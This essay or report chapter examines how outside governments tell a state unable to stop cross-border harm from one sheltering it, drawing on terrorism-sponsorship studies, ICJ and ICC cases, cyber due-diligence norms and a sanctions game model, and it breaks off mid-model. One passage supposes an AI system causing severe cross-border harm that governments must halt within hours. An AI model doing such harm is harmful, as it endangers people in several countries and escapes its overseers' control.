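# Telling a State That Cannot Act from One That Will Not

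## Why the distinction matters and what counts as inability

When a criminal gang, an armed group or a machine does harm across a border, the state where it operates is usually best placed to stop it. This host state sometimes says that it cannot. Its police may say they cannot find the people behind a piece of ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals data so that its operators can demand payment), or its army may say it does not control the district where a fraud ring has its buildings. The outside governments, those that suffer the harm or expect to, must then decide whether to believe the host state.

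Incapacity and sheltering are hard to tell apart because inaction looks much the same whatever its cause. Incapacity means that a host state would stop the activity but lacks the knowledge, legal power, skill, equipment or control of territory to do so, while sheltering means that it could stop the activity and knowingly lets it go on. The political scientist Daniel Byman (2008), in *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, gives the example of Yemen and Jordan. Terrorist cells operated in both countries, in Jordan despite a fierce government campaign against them and in Yemen with a good deal of official indulgence, and outsiders had trouble telling the two situations apart. An outside government cannot easily check for itself, because the government whose word is in doubt is usually better informed. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Turning a Blind Eye*, Byman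 observed that the best foreign intelligence is not as good as even mediocre domestic intelligence.

Mistaking inability for unwillingness, or the reverse, does harm because the two call for opposite responses. A host state that cannot act needs help, such as training, equipment or foreign investigators. One that shelters offenders needs a reason to stop, so outside governments use exposure, sanctions and other pressure. Sanctions on a government that cannot act will punish it without stopping the offenders, and may leave its police with less money. Help for a government that shelters offenders can give money and intelligence to the people protecting them. International law also treats the two conditions differently, and a capable government may have good reasons to pretend to be weak.

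American aid to Pakistan after 11 September 2001 had mixed results. The United States pledged $3 billion in security and development aid, and hundreds of Pakistani officials worked with the Americans on arrests, including those of senior al-Qaeda figures. But Byman (2005), in *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, records that several of the banned militant groups that fought in Kashmir re-formed under other names.

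### Five things a government may lack

When a state says "we cannot," the answer is vague, and an outside government gains a lot by asking exactly what the state lacks. Byman's two studies contain an example of each main possibility.

| What the government lacks | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the activity | Indonesia, before 2001, did not know how much support al-Qaeda had on its soil |
| Legal power | A US judge refused to extradite a member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) who had killed a British soldier, because the law exempted political offences |
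| Technical skill | Saudi Arabia, before September 2001, had no financial regulatory system with which to follow money through charities |
| Control of the territory | Lebanon's army, in 2008, was too weak to clamp down on the armed movement Hizballah |
| Control of its own agencies | Members of Yemen's leading counterterrorism service apparently helped 23 jihadists to escape from prison |

These kinds of inability differ in how long they last and who can end them. Ignorance ends soonest. Once another government has given the host state a name and an address, the host state can still say it doubts the information, but it can no longer claim to have none.

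A legal bar, meaning a rule of the host state's own law that it gives as its reason for not acting, is an odder case because it can be both real and convenient. The exemption for political offences bound American judges, but the American government could try to change it. In May 1986, under British pressure, President Reagan helped to push through the Senate a treaty under which violent acts no longer counted as political offences. For years before that, the law had been only part of the reason why the United States did not act. Byman notes that for part of the 1970s the FBI ignored the IRA's efforts to raise money and buy weapons in the United States, and that Irish-American votes made a crackdown unattractive.

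Developing investigative skill takes longer than passing a statute, because the state has to train investigators and then keep them. Gaining control of territory may take even longer, and may require a war that the government could lose.

### Weakness by choice

Some governments are weak because they chose to be, and Byman's 2005 definition of passive sponsorship of terrorism allows for this. A regime is a passive sponsor if it knowingly lets a group raise money, recruit, enjoy a sanctuary or otherwise flourish, but gives the group no direct aid itself. The help comes from others in the country, often political parties or wealthy merchants with no formal tie to the government, and the regime either has the capacity to stop them or "has chosen not to develop this capacity".

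The definition excludes states that deliberately arm or fund a group, which are active sponsors. Governments that try to suppress terrorism and fail (Byman's example is Spain and the Basque separatists) are not sponsors at all, and neither are governments that do not know what is going on. The definition also excludes countries that want to act but lack the means, which Byman calls the most important exclusion. His later paper blurs this line by defining passive sponsorship as deliberate inaction and then listing incapacity among its types. The earlier article is more useful here because it separates incapacity, sheltering, and chosen incapacity, in which a state cannot act today because it earlier decided not to build or keep the means.

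Saudi Arabia is the clearest example. Before 2003, charities and private donors in the kingdom were an important source of money for al-Qaeda and for related causes abroad. The government failed to stop them partly because it was weak. It did not oversee its charities and had few competent officials. Because it did not tax its citizens, it often did not collect the basic financial data that enforcement relies on.

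But the royal family also had motives for leaving things as they were. Many of the jihadist causes were popular at home. The rulers believed that they had dealt with al-Qaeda inside the kingdom in the mid-1990s, and they may have feared that a confrontation would bring attacks. Byman writes that many of the gaps had long been known and that the government made few efforts to close them. It also gave little help with requests that required less capacity. Sometime after the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa, American officials asked for information on the employees of al Haramain, a Saudi charity, and their connections to Osama bin Laden. According to the 9/11 Commission staff, they "received no substantive responses". A slow bureaucracy could also explain this, but looking into a charity's employees takes much less work than tracing its money.

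On 12 May 2003 attackers struck residential compounds in Saudi Arabia and 34 people died. A second attack in November killed 17. The government responded with measures that Byman describes as unprecedented. It tightened its rules on informal money transfers, restricted charitable donations abroad and published the names and photographs of its most wanted suspects. The Congressional Research Service's *Saudi Arabia* also lists a joint task force with the United States, a law against money laundering, a ban on cash collections at mosques and the closure of unlicensed money exchanges. Levitt and Henderson (2003) report in *Waging the War on Terror* that the authorities had arrested hundreds of terrorist operatives by the end of that year.

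The kingdom's quick measures do not show that it had been able to act all along, because most of them needed little more than a decision. A government can ban cash collections at mosques whenever it chooses. Training people takes longer, and Byman expected that even the most dramatic change of intention would bring only modest results for many years. The kingdom's intentions had also changed only in part. A task force cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bipartisan Panel Commends U.S. and Saudi Efforts to Disrupt Terrorist Financing* found no evidence that the kingdom had publicly punished any individual for financing terrorism. Byman's 2008 paper describes a government far more energetic against fundraising inside the kingdom than against fundraising for causes abroad.

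American pressure and the attacks at home both moved the Saudi rulers, and their effects cannot be cleanly separated. The pressure had been heavy since September 2001 and had already produced some cooperation, but the attacks produced much more. In both cases, capacity grew after priorities changed. The claim "we cannot" had been partly true, but the inability was partly the result of earlier choices.

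This raises the question of how far back to look, since no government can build every capacity and almost any weakness can be traced to an earlier budget decision. Pakistan's weak control of its tribal areas, for example, came from a colonial-era practice of ruling through local leaders that successive governments had continued. Byman proposes judging a regime by its effort rather than its absolute capability. That seems right, though a government can stage effort. He quotes a senior US intelligence official who predicted in 2004 that Pakistan would send its army into the tribal areas to placate Washington, and that the units would consistently arrive "just a bit tardy" when there was a major target to capture.

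A state can also stay weak without any one person having chosen it. Spruk (2026), in *Statehood Without Capacity*, models a country with two rival elite groups, each of which either supports a unified government or keeps its own fief. Unification requires both groups to agree. If a fief brings its holder enough patronage and private income, the country stays divided even though everyone knows that the division harms it. Foreign aid can then prolong the division by softening its consequences, unless donors tie the money to real administrative change. The argument is theoretical, and its main application, to Palestine, is contested, so it shows how such a division could persist but not how often this happens.

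Chosen incapacity calls for some pressure and some help from an outside government. Pressure can change the state's decision not to build the means to act, and help can supply those means faster, but neither can produce a trained police unit within days.

### Which part of the state is speaking

A government is seldom a single actor that either wants to stop the harm or does not, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. A justice ministry may sincerely say that it cannot find a suspect while a security service of the same state is protecting him. Byman distinguishes the central leadership from bureaucracies that act without its knowledge and from powerful groups in society, such as religious organisations, that may defy it. He adds that leaders may deliberately stay ignorant by not asking.

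When Byman wrote, the standard example was Pakistan's main intelligence agency, the ISI, which reportedly channelled resources to Islamist militants and tipped them off about the government's own counterterrorism operations. The question was whether it was disobeying President Musharraf or working for him. William Milam, a former US ambassador, said Musharraf had firm control of the agency, and other officials pointed out that the image of a "rogue" ISI helped Musharraf's government keep Western goodwill while it backed anti-Western causes. Musharraf had also put loyalists in the agency's most senior posts, though Byman found the situation less clear in the lower ranks. He is more confident about Iran, where he thinks any real rogue behaviour by the Revolutionary Guards would quickly come to light and end, because the Supreme Leader appoints their commander and the Guards' leaders sit on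 senior decision-making bodies.

A divided state is therefore harder to judge, for two reasons. An official's honesty is weak evidence, because he may not know what his colleagues are doing. It is also more useful to ask whether the state's leaders could control the agency protecting the offenders but have not tried than whether the state as a whole is willing to act. If they could, the situation is close to sheltering, whatever the justice ministry believes. If they could not, the state is unable to act, and this is especially dangerous because any intelligence that outsiders share may reach the offenders.

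### How evidence should move a judgement

Much of what outside governments observe, such as an absence of arrests, does not help them because it fits both explanations. Heuer (1999) offers a method for such cases in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he has the analyst draw up a table with the rival explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then ask how well each item discriminates between them, a property he calls diagnosticity. Here, evidence is diagnostic if it is much more likely to appear when the host state is sheltering than when it is incapable, or the reverse.

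Holland's *Voting for Forbearance* (2015) offers one possible test for telling inability from unwillingness. It examines why Latin American politicians let poor people squat on land and sell goods in the street without permits. Holland defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law", and argues that when a state lacks staff and money, its enforcement is equally weak against all offenders. Enforcement that is hard on some offenders and absent for others therefore suggests a choice.

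Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of every 100 sheltering states enforce the law unevenly, against 15 out of every 100 incapable ones. The sign is four times likelier under sheltering. Take an outside government that begins at even odds, as if it faced 200 cases, half of each kind. It would see uneven enforcement in 75 of them, of which 60 are sheltering, so the probability of sheltering rises from 50% to 80%. In terms of odds:

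$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{60}{15} = \frac{4}{1}, \qquad \frac{4}{4+1} = 80\%$$

If the outside government looks for unevenness and finds none, 125 cases remain, 40 of them sheltering, so the probability of sheltering falls to 32%.

The starting estimate matters as much as the sign. A government that initially put the probability of sheltering at 20% would reach only 50% on the same evidence. In the book's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer warns that assumptions about another country's national interest can drive a conclusion more than the evidence does. He asks analysts to state those assumptions and test whether different ones would change the result. Repeated reports can also mislead. Two independent signs of this strength would take even odds to 16 to 1, about 94%, but two reports of the same released suspect count as one sign.

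The ratio of four also overstates the strength of Holland's test. She acknowledges that governments can deliberately withdraw resources to avoid enforcing the law, which would make enforcement uniformly weak and look like real incapacity. She also notes that states which struggle with routine policing sometimes manage an impressive crackdown, so a single successful raid does not prove that the police could do the same every week. Some evidence, such as the lack of a cybercrime unit, is consistent with both real and chosen incapacity. Only the history can then separate them, by showing whether the government knew of the problem and what it did with the money and offers of training it had.

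It took outsiders years to tell with any confidence what Saudi Arabia had been unable to do and what it had been unwilling to do. In an AI emergency, in which an AI system is causing or threatening severe harm across borders and someone must stop it quickly, outside governments might have to make the same judgement about the host state within hours.

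## What international law asks of a state that says it cannot act

Four bodies of international law deal with a government's claim that it cannot stop harm coming from its territory, and they differ on who has to prove the claim and what follows if it is true. In one leading case, real incapacity cleared the host state of blame, but under the doctrine that some governments use to justify military action abroad, the same incapacity can expose it to an attack.

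Lawyers treat whether the host state has broken the law, in which case it may owe compensation, as a separate question from whether the victim state may act on the host state's territory without permission. A host state that has broken no law could therefore still have foreign forces operating on its territory.

### The Corfu Channel case

The oldest of these rules comes from a dispute about naval mines. On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north through the Corfu Channel, the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and a second destroyer, *Volage*, struck another while towing her. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same area. Albania responded to Britain's accusations by saying that it had no navy to lay mines with and had not known about these. The case went to the International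 Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states.

Britain hardly tried to prove that Albania had laid the mines itself. It argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and it called a witness who said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers a few days before the explosions. The ICJ (1949) did not decide whether he was telling the truth, but it found the evidence insufficient because so grave a charge required more certainty. Britain's last argument was that, whoever laid the mines, Albania must at least have known about it. The Court accepted this argument without ever finding out who had laid them.

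The judges accepted that a state does not necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory. Control of the territory does not by itself make the state responsible or shift the burden of proof. But a victim usually cannot investigate inside another country's borders, so the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court added that a host state asked for an explanation cannot merely plead ignorance. Up to a point, it may have to describe how it has used its means of finding out. This modest duty is directly relevant to a state's claim that it cannot act, because a government that has really tried will usually have something to describe.

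The ICJ relied first on Albania's behaviour. Albania kept a close watch on the channel. In May 1946 one of its coastal batteries had fired towards two British cruisers, and the officer who commanded the coastal defences in the fortnight before the explosions testified that look-outs had to report every movement to him. After the British swept the channel in November, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British ships but did not protest against the minefield, although a foreign minefield laid without its consent would have been a very serious violation of its sovereignty. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, while Albania opened no inquiry. To the Court, this suggested that Albania knew of the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

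The judges then sent naval experts to test whether Albanian look-outs could have missed the minelaying. The experts estimated that the minelayers had needed between two and two and a half hours and had passed about 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts stood at a monastery where Albania said it had kept a look-out post, while a small motor ship without lights sailed past. They could hear its engine at 1,800 metres and see it at about 1,900 metres. They concluded that a normal look-out must have noticed the minelaying.

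Albania's silence about the mines is a good example of diagnostic evidence. A government that discovered a minefield that someone else had laid 500 metres off its coast would almost certainly complain, whereas one that had known all along might well say nothing.

The Court found that Albania knew about the mines and should have warned shipping. A look-out post had reported the British squadron at about one o'clock, nearly two hours before the first explosion, so the coastal authorities had time to send a signal even if the mines had been laid only the night before. Albania's lack of a navy was a good defence against the charge that it had laid the mines itself, but it did not excuse the failure to send a warning. Outside governments can apply the same reasoning by identifying the least demanding step the host state could have taken and checking whether it took it.

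### Congo v. Uganda

The ICJ later had to judge a government that, unlike Albania with its look-outs above the strait, had almost nobody in the area in question. In June 1999 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) sued Uganda over its invasion of the eastern Congo. Uganda counterclaimed that successive Congolese governments had supported or tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from Congolese soil. The relevant part of the counterclaim covers 1994 to May 1997, the end of President Mobutu's rule, when the country was called Zaire.

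The DRC accepted that the rebels had operated on its territory since at least 1986 (Tomka, 2005, *Declaration of Judge Tomka*), so the dispute was about the state's capacity to act, rather than its knowledge, as in the Corfu Channel case. The Court found too little evidence that Zaire had actively supported the rebels. It then considered what it called the duty of vigilance, under which a state must not tolerate or acquiesce in armed activity on its territory against another state.

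The Court sided with the DRC on this point. Kooijmans (2005), a judge who disagreed, summarises its reasoning. Uganda had argued that the rebels could operate unimpeded because the central government had been almost completely absent from the border region throughout Mobutu's 32 years in power. The Court observed that neither Zaire nor Uganda had been able to stop the rebel groups there. It could not conclude from the evidence that Zaire's inaction amounted to tolerating or acquiescing in what they did. Uganda's own description of the region thus helped defeat its claim. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005), the judges rejected the whole counter-claim by fourteen votes to three.

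Inability was therefore a complete defence. The majority did not examine why a government had left part of its country unattended for three decades, so its reasoning gives no obvious way to hold a state responsible for incapacity it chose.

Kooijmans thought the majority had wrongly put the burden of proof on Uganda, which could hardly be expected to prove what Zaire's government was capable of. He thought a state with a duty of vigilance should show what efforts it had made and what difficulties it had met. By this standard, the DRC had proved its case only for the months from October 1996 to May 1997, during the first civil war, when government authority in the east had almost vanished. For the years before that, he wrote, the DRC had not even tried to provide evidence. He added that mountains never justify a government's making no effort, though they may be the reason its efforts failed.

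Tomka reached the same result through a presumption. The duty of vigilance concerns conduct, so a state that does its best and fails has not broken it. In his view, harm to a neighbour creates a presumption, though not proof, that the host state was not vigilant, and the state must rebut it by showing what it did. He was also stricter than Kooijmans about ungoverned areas. Kooijmans would apparently have excused Zaire for the months in which its authority had collapsed, but Tomka held that the duty still applies in a region where the government is absent. Otherwise, he reasoned, a neighbour attacked from that region would be justified in stepping in to stop the attacks itself.

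These two opinions suit the problem better than the majority's approach, though they are not the law. The host state knows what orders it gave, where its troops were and whom it arrested, and the victim mostly does not. But a collapsing government may keep few records of its efforts, so a presumption against it could penalise it for its weakness. The Corfu Channel judgment suggests a compromise in which the accuser keeps the burden of proof but the host state must explain what it did with the means it had, which even a government too weak to arrest anyone can usually do.

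### Due diligence in cyberspace

Lawyers now usually call the duty in these two cases due diligence. A state that knows harm to other states is coming from its territory must take reasonable steps against it. For computer networks, governments most often cite norm 13(c), named after its paragraph in a 2015 report by a UN Group of Governmental Experts. Under this norm, states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" committed with information technology.

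In 2021, a later group of experts from 25 states spelled out what this means in practice. Once a state becomes aware of the activity, or another state notifies it in good faith, it should take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and deal with the problem. The experts expected only what is within the state's capacity, and they did not expect any state to monitor everything on its networks. A state that knows of the activity but lacks the means to stop it may consider asking other states or private companies for help. The victim should notify the host state, and the host state should acknowledge the message, which does not mean it agrees with the contents. The experts also restated the Corfu Channel principle in modern form, saying that an attack from a country's territory or infrastructure does not by itself make that country responsible.

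A state that lacks capacity therefore has to do less, but it still has to do something. Even a government with no cybercrime unit can answer an email and pass the information to somebody who understands it. But the text is weakest where it is needed to detect a false claim of incapacity. A host state that says it lacks the means "may consider" asking for help, so one that asks nobody has not clearly fallen short. The experts also did not say how much evidence a notification should contain or who should decide whether the host state really lacks the capacity.

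It is disputed whether any of this binds states. The UN experts described their norms as voluntary. Their groups could adopt conclusions only by consensus, and Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) write in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* that they therefore did little more than acknowledge that key rules of international law apply to cyber operations, without analysing how. The UN General Assembly endorsed the groups' reports, but this did not make the norms binding. As Schmitt and Pakkam note, states make law through treaties or through custom, which arises when they follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it.

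Governments that regard the duty as binding, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, treat the Corfu Channel principle as a general one that covers computers as well as coastal waters. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law sponsored by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, takes the same view. It holds that a state must take all feasible measures to end seriously harmful operations from its territory, though most of its experts rejected a general duty to prevent such operations in advance. The United States, Britain and Israel have said that they do not see enough state practice to support a binding rule for cyberspace. Britain has also pointed out that states chose to call this a non-binding norm, which suggests that they did not already consider themselves bound.

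The disagreement over whether due diligence is binding mainly affects how a victim state may respond. If it is binding, a breach can entitle the victim to take countermeasures, which are non-violent acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disrupting a server in the host state. If it is voluntary, the victim is limited to responses that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats. In either case, the victim still has to decide whether the host state could have done more.

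The norm's wording is also a difficulty, because an "internationally wrongful act" in international law is normally something a state does, and a ransomware gang working for itself is not a state. The 2021 experts mentioned non-state actors, however, and most governments that rely on the norm read it as covering criminals. An AI system that nobody is directing would fit the text even less well, although the broader Corfu Channel principle might cover it, because that principle concerns the rights of the harmed state.

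### The "unwilling or unable" test

In Congo v. Uganda, the ICJ also held that Uganda had no right to use force in self-defence against the DRC, because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the DRC. Judge Koroma defended this holding in a declaration attached to the ICJ's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. He wrote that if a state opposes the rebels on its territory but is powerless to stop them, the situation is a threat to the peace that calls for UN Security Council action, and the neighbour gains no right to respond on its own.

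Kooijmans found this too restrictive. He argued that attacks launched from an area where government authority has almost disappeared are still armed attacks, and that it is unreasonable to deny the victim state the right to defend itself merely because no state attacked it. Its response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. He would have accepted Uganda's seizure of towns and airports near the border in August 1998, but he thought Uganda grossly overstepped the limits when it sent a battalion to occupy the airport at Kisangani, far from the border.

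Under the "unwilling or unable" test, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a non-state group may use force against that group in another country if that country consents, or if it is unwilling or unable to suppress the threat. The United States, Israel, Russia and Turkey have invoked the test. Whether it is law remains contested. Deeks (2013) defends the test in *The Geography of Cyber Conflict* but acknowledges critics such as Kevin Jon Heller, who finds too little state practice, and too little evidence that states regard themselves as bound, to make it customary law.

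Unlike the other tests, the "unwilling or unable" test does not require the victim state to decide whether the host state is incapable of stopping the attack or is sheltering the attackers, because both lead to the same result. The victim must still rule out that the host is willing and able to stop the attack but needs more time.

The test also applies only to serious attacks. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, every state that has addressed the question judges whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its consequences, and there is wide agreement that substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects is enough. Many states set a higher threshold for an "armed attack", which triggers the right of self-defence, and most ransomware would not reach it.

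Deeks illustrates the cyber version with a hypothetical case. Someone hacks into the Israeli air force's command centre and feeds false coordinates to its aircraft, and two jets crash into the sea. The attack is running through servers in Turkey, and the code bears the marks of the Lebanese movement Hizballah. Israel could disable the servers itself, but Deeks argues that it must first consider whether Turkey is willing and able to stop the attack. She proposes five factors, drawn from past practice, for assessing this.

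The victim state should prefer the host state's consent or cooperation to acting alone. Consent avoids a clash between the two governments and gives the victim state access to people who know the networks. But there may be no time to negotiate during an attack. Deeks suggests that states could agree in advance on the conditions under which one may act in the other's networks. She points to U.S. agreements with other states that already allow each side to board the other's ships when it suspects them of carrying material for weapons of mass destruction.

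If the host state has not consented, the victim should ask it to end the attack and give it adequate time to respond. Deeks makes an exception where the victim believes that the host state is colluding with the attackers or would tip them off, and she names Russia and China as countries where this is a serious concern. The danger is greater online because attackers who are warned can easily move to servers in another country. But she warns that too broad an exception would upset the balance between security and sovereignty. The exception is also somewhat circular, because a victim that already believes the host state is sheltering the attackers can skip the request, which is one of the best ways to find out whether it is.

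The next factor is the host state's control and capacity. For an ordinary armed group, the question is whether the government controls the area and whether its police and soldiers can act there. In a cyber attack, the attackers are probably not in the country, so capacity depends on how skilled the host state's technicians are compared with the attackers. This is hard for other governments to judge, because states keep their cyber capabilities secret, whereas trade publications list their tanks and aircraft. A host state may therefore have to reveal some of its skills to show that it can deal with the attack, and it may prefer not to.

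The victim should also assess the host state's plan. If a reasonable state would expect the plan to work, the victim should accept it, even if it would rather act itself. A plan to shut down a server succeeds or fails almost at once, while a military plan may take weeks. Deeks would therefore usually let the host state try first, unless the attack is so serious that there is no time for trial and error.

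Deeks raises a harder case, in which the host state's plan would work but would cause damage that the victim's own plan would avoid. She writes that the victim would have at least a credible argument that the host state was "unable" to suppress the threat responsibly. This stretches the word a long way, because a government that can stop an attack clumsily is not incapable in any ordinary sense. The victim's confidence in its own precision may also be misplaced. Deeks cites a 2008 American operation against a single Saudi website that accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers, some of them in Germany and Texas.

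Last, the victim should look at the host state's record. A government that has stopped earlier attacks when asked has earned some trust, and a victim will find it harder to defend bypassing it.

Critics object that such a test lets strong states judge weak ones. The victim state decides for itself whether the host state has failed, and no court reviews that decision before the victim launches missiles or malicious code. Only states that can act abroad can use the doctrine, and the states most likely to fail the test have weak armies and police. Mexico has raised doubts about such claims at the United Nations, and Brazil holds that self-defence requires an attack by a state or one attributable to it. Deeks concedes part of the point when she writes that other states will rarely accuse the United States of being unwilling or unable to stop a cyber threat.

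She responds by offering her factors to give the test more content, arguing that its lack of substance and procedure makes it harder to apply and less legitimate as a restraint on states. If the victim must ask the host state first, wait, and weigh its answer, a weak host state gets a chance to respond, and other governments can later criticise a victim that skipped a step. She also argues that such a rule would serve American interests. Many people regard the United States as a major source of cyber attacks and of networks of hijacked computers, so American officials have reason to want a rule that makes foreign governments come to them before acting against American machines. This argument is stronger for cyber operations than for air strikes, because a fairly weak country can attack a server in a powerful one.

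The reply answers only part of the objection. Clear factors make abuse easier to criticise afterwards, but the victim state still applies them alone and under pressure, and no government has to follow them because they are one scholar's proposal. They are probably most useful as a guide to what a government should record. A government that can show when it sent its request, what the request contained and how long it waited will have a much better case than one that can only report its suspicions.

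### Article 17 and the two Libyan cases

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), treats unwillingness and inability as separate conditions, each with its own signs. The ICC tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity, but is meant to do so only when national courts do not genuinely deal with a case. Article 17 sets out how the ICC's judges decide whether national courts have done so.

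To decide whether a state is unwilling, the judges consider whether its proceedings are meant to shield the suspect, have been unjustifiably delayed, or lack independence or impartiality. Delay and partiality count only if they are inconsistent with an intention to bring the person to justice. To decide whether a state is unable, the judges ask whether its judicial system has totally or substantially collapsed, or is unavailable, and whether for that reason the state cannot obtain the suspect or the evidence, or cannot otherwise carry out its proceedings. The failure must have one of these effects on the case, so a poor or slow court system is not enough by itself.

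If a state is doing nothing, the ICC may go ahead without deciding whether the state cannot or will not act. To keep a case, a state must prove, with specific and convincing evidence, that it is investigating the same person for substantially the same conduct.

A government that challenges the ICC's right to hear a case wants to look capable, whereas one that does not want to act against ransomware gangs or militants gains by looking weak, which is why a claim of inability is usually suspect. The judges therefore had to test a claim that the government could act, but they needed much the same kind of evidence as a claim of inability would require.

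In June 2011, during the Libyan uprising, the ICC issued arrest warrants for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan leader, and for Abdullah Al-Senussi, the head of military intelligence. After the regime fell, the new Libyan government asked the ICC to let Libyan courts try both men. The ICC refused in Gaddafi's case and agreed in Al-Senussi's.

The main difference between the cases of Gaddafi and Al-Senussi was who held each man. A militia from the town of Zintan had captured Gaddafi in November 2011 and held him there. When the ICC's judges first ruled on his case, in May 2013, the government in Tripoli had still not persuaded the militia to hand him over. The judges also found that the government lacked full control of some detention centres, could not adequately protect witnesses and had failed to find Gaddafi a lawyer. They accepted that Libya had a working justice system in general,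 but concluded that it was unavailable for this case. The government held Al-Senussi in a prison in Tripoli, after Mauritania had arrested him and sent him to Libya in September 2012.

Libya had also proved much more about its investigation of Al-Senussi than about its investigation of Gaddafi. In Gaddafi's case it showed that investigators had looked into some separate episodes, but the judges could not tell from the material whether Libya was pursuing the same case as the ICC. In Al-Senussi's case it produced more witness statements and documents. The judges found no sign that Libya was trying to shield him, and they did not regard about a year and a half of investigation as an unjustified delay. Al-Senussi, like Gaddafi, had no lawyer, which the judges treated as a problem that might later prevent a trial but had not yet done so.

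Libya's challenge in the Gaddafi case took nearly 25 months to resolve, from 1 May 2012 to the final ruling on 21 May 2014. Its challenge in the Al-Senussi case took nearly 16, from 2 April 2013 to 24 July 2014. The appeal judges in Gaddafi's case relied only on Libya's failure to show that it was investigating the same case. They did not decide whether the finding of inability was right, even though the neat comparison between the two men depends on it.

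Later events supported it all the same. In July 2015 a court in Tripoli sentenced both men to death, Gaddafi in his absence because the militia still had not given him up. The trial also showed a limit of Article 17. UN human rights officials later concluded that it had fallen short of international fair-trial standards. But the ICC's appeal judges had already held in Al-Senussi's case that unfairness to the accused does not in itself show unwillingness, unless it is so extreme that the proceedings can no longer provide any genuine justice. Article 17 is meant mainly for governments that protect suspects, and Libya was plainly not protecting Al-Senussi.

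The two cases show that a general verdict on a state's capacity settles little. The same government, with the same ministries and courts, could try one man in person but could not get hold of the other. An outside government would likewise learn more by asking who controls a particular building or server than by asking whether the host state is strong or weak.

### Why the tests are slow

All four tests depend on a state's effort relative to its means, but they differ in how they assess this, how they treat a state that truly has no means, and how long they take.

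| Test | Who must show what | Effect of real inability | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel and Congo v. Uganda | The victim must prove knowledge or toleration, though it may use indirect evidence; Kooijmans and Tomka would make the host state prove its efforts | Excuses the host state from what it could not do | Over 29 months from the explosions to judgment in Corfu Channel; nearly 78 from filing to judgment in Congo v. Uganda |
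| Norm 13(c) | The victim should notify in good faith; nobody has a defined burden of proof | Lowers what others may expect | No set time |
| "Unwilling or unable" | The victim judges for itself; Deeks would have it ask first | May permit force against the group on the host state's territory | As long as the victim is prepared to wait |
| Article 17 | The state that wants to keep the case must prove that it is investigating | The ICC may take the case | Nearly 25 months for Gaddafi, nearly 16 for Al-Senussi |

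The courts are slow because they assign blame or jurisdiction after the event, and a mistaken verdict would be worse for them than a late one. Both sides have to see the evidence and answer it. The experts in the Corfu Channel case had to travel to Albania and wait for a dark night. The judges took far longer to decide that Uganda owed $325 million than to decide that it was responsible. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* records that they settled the sum on 9 February 2022, more than sixteen years after the main judgment.

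Norm 13(c) could in principle work within a day, since notifying a government and acknowledging the message take minutes. But no institution decides whether the host state's answer is true. The victim state can apply the "unwilling or unable" test as quickly as it wants because it makes the decision itself.

The ICJ can act quickly when it does not have to establish the facts first. In June 2000, during the fighting, the DRC asked it for an emergency order against Uganda. Twelve days later, on 1 July, the judges told both countries to refrain from armed action that might aggravate the dispute. They did not have to decide who was responsible or whether anyone was unable to comply. The Court later found that Ugandan troops kept violating the laws of war almost until their final withdrawal in June 2003.

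## Why a capable state gains by claiming weakness

Outside governments tend to help a host state that cannot act against a violent group and to punish one that will not, so a state that secretly backs such a group has good reason to claim it is helpless. If other governments believe the claim, the state avoids punishment, keeps its trade, and may even receive money that it can pass on to the group.

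Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*. They dropped the assumption, common in earlier research on sanctions, that governments can tell states that sponsor terrorists from states that merely host them. In their model, a terrorist group operates from a state's territory. A sponsor wants the group to succeed and helps it, while a mere host wants it to fail but cannot fully control it.

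A state that only hosts a group is in roughly the same position as one that lacks capacity. A sponsor does more than a state that shelters offenders, because it pays for the group's campaign and decides whether the group attacks. The model leaves out governments that only look away, although they have much the same reason to pretend to be weak.

### The players and their moves

The game's three players are an outside government, a violent group and the host state. A random draw first makes the host state either a sponsor or a mere host. The state knows which it is, but the outside government has only an estimate.

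A sponsor then chooses whether to back an attack or leave things as they are. If the state is a mere host, the group makes that choice itself. The outside government sees any attack but not who decided on it, and either imposes economic sanctions on the host state or keeps trading with it. The group's campaign then succeeds or fails. The outside government gets 1 if the campaign fails and 0 if it succeeds, less its costs. A mere host also wants the campaign to fail, while a sponsor wants it to succeed.

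Everything else depends on a few quantities:

- The group has some chance of success when the host state neither helps nor hinders it. The symbol for this is $p$.
- The host state has a capacity, $b$, which runs from 1 for a very weak state to 2 for a strong one. Bapat and colleagues place Yemen near the bottom and Saudi Arabia near the top. A sponsor multiplies the group's chance by $b$, and a mere host divides it by $b$.
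- Backing the group costs a sponsor $k$, and fighting costs the group $c_T$.
- Economic ties have a value, $\varphi$ (phi). Sanctions cost the host state $\varphi$ and the outside government $b\varphi$, because trade with a capable state is worth more.
- The outside government starts with an estimate, $\Omega$ (omega), of the probability that it faces a sponsor.

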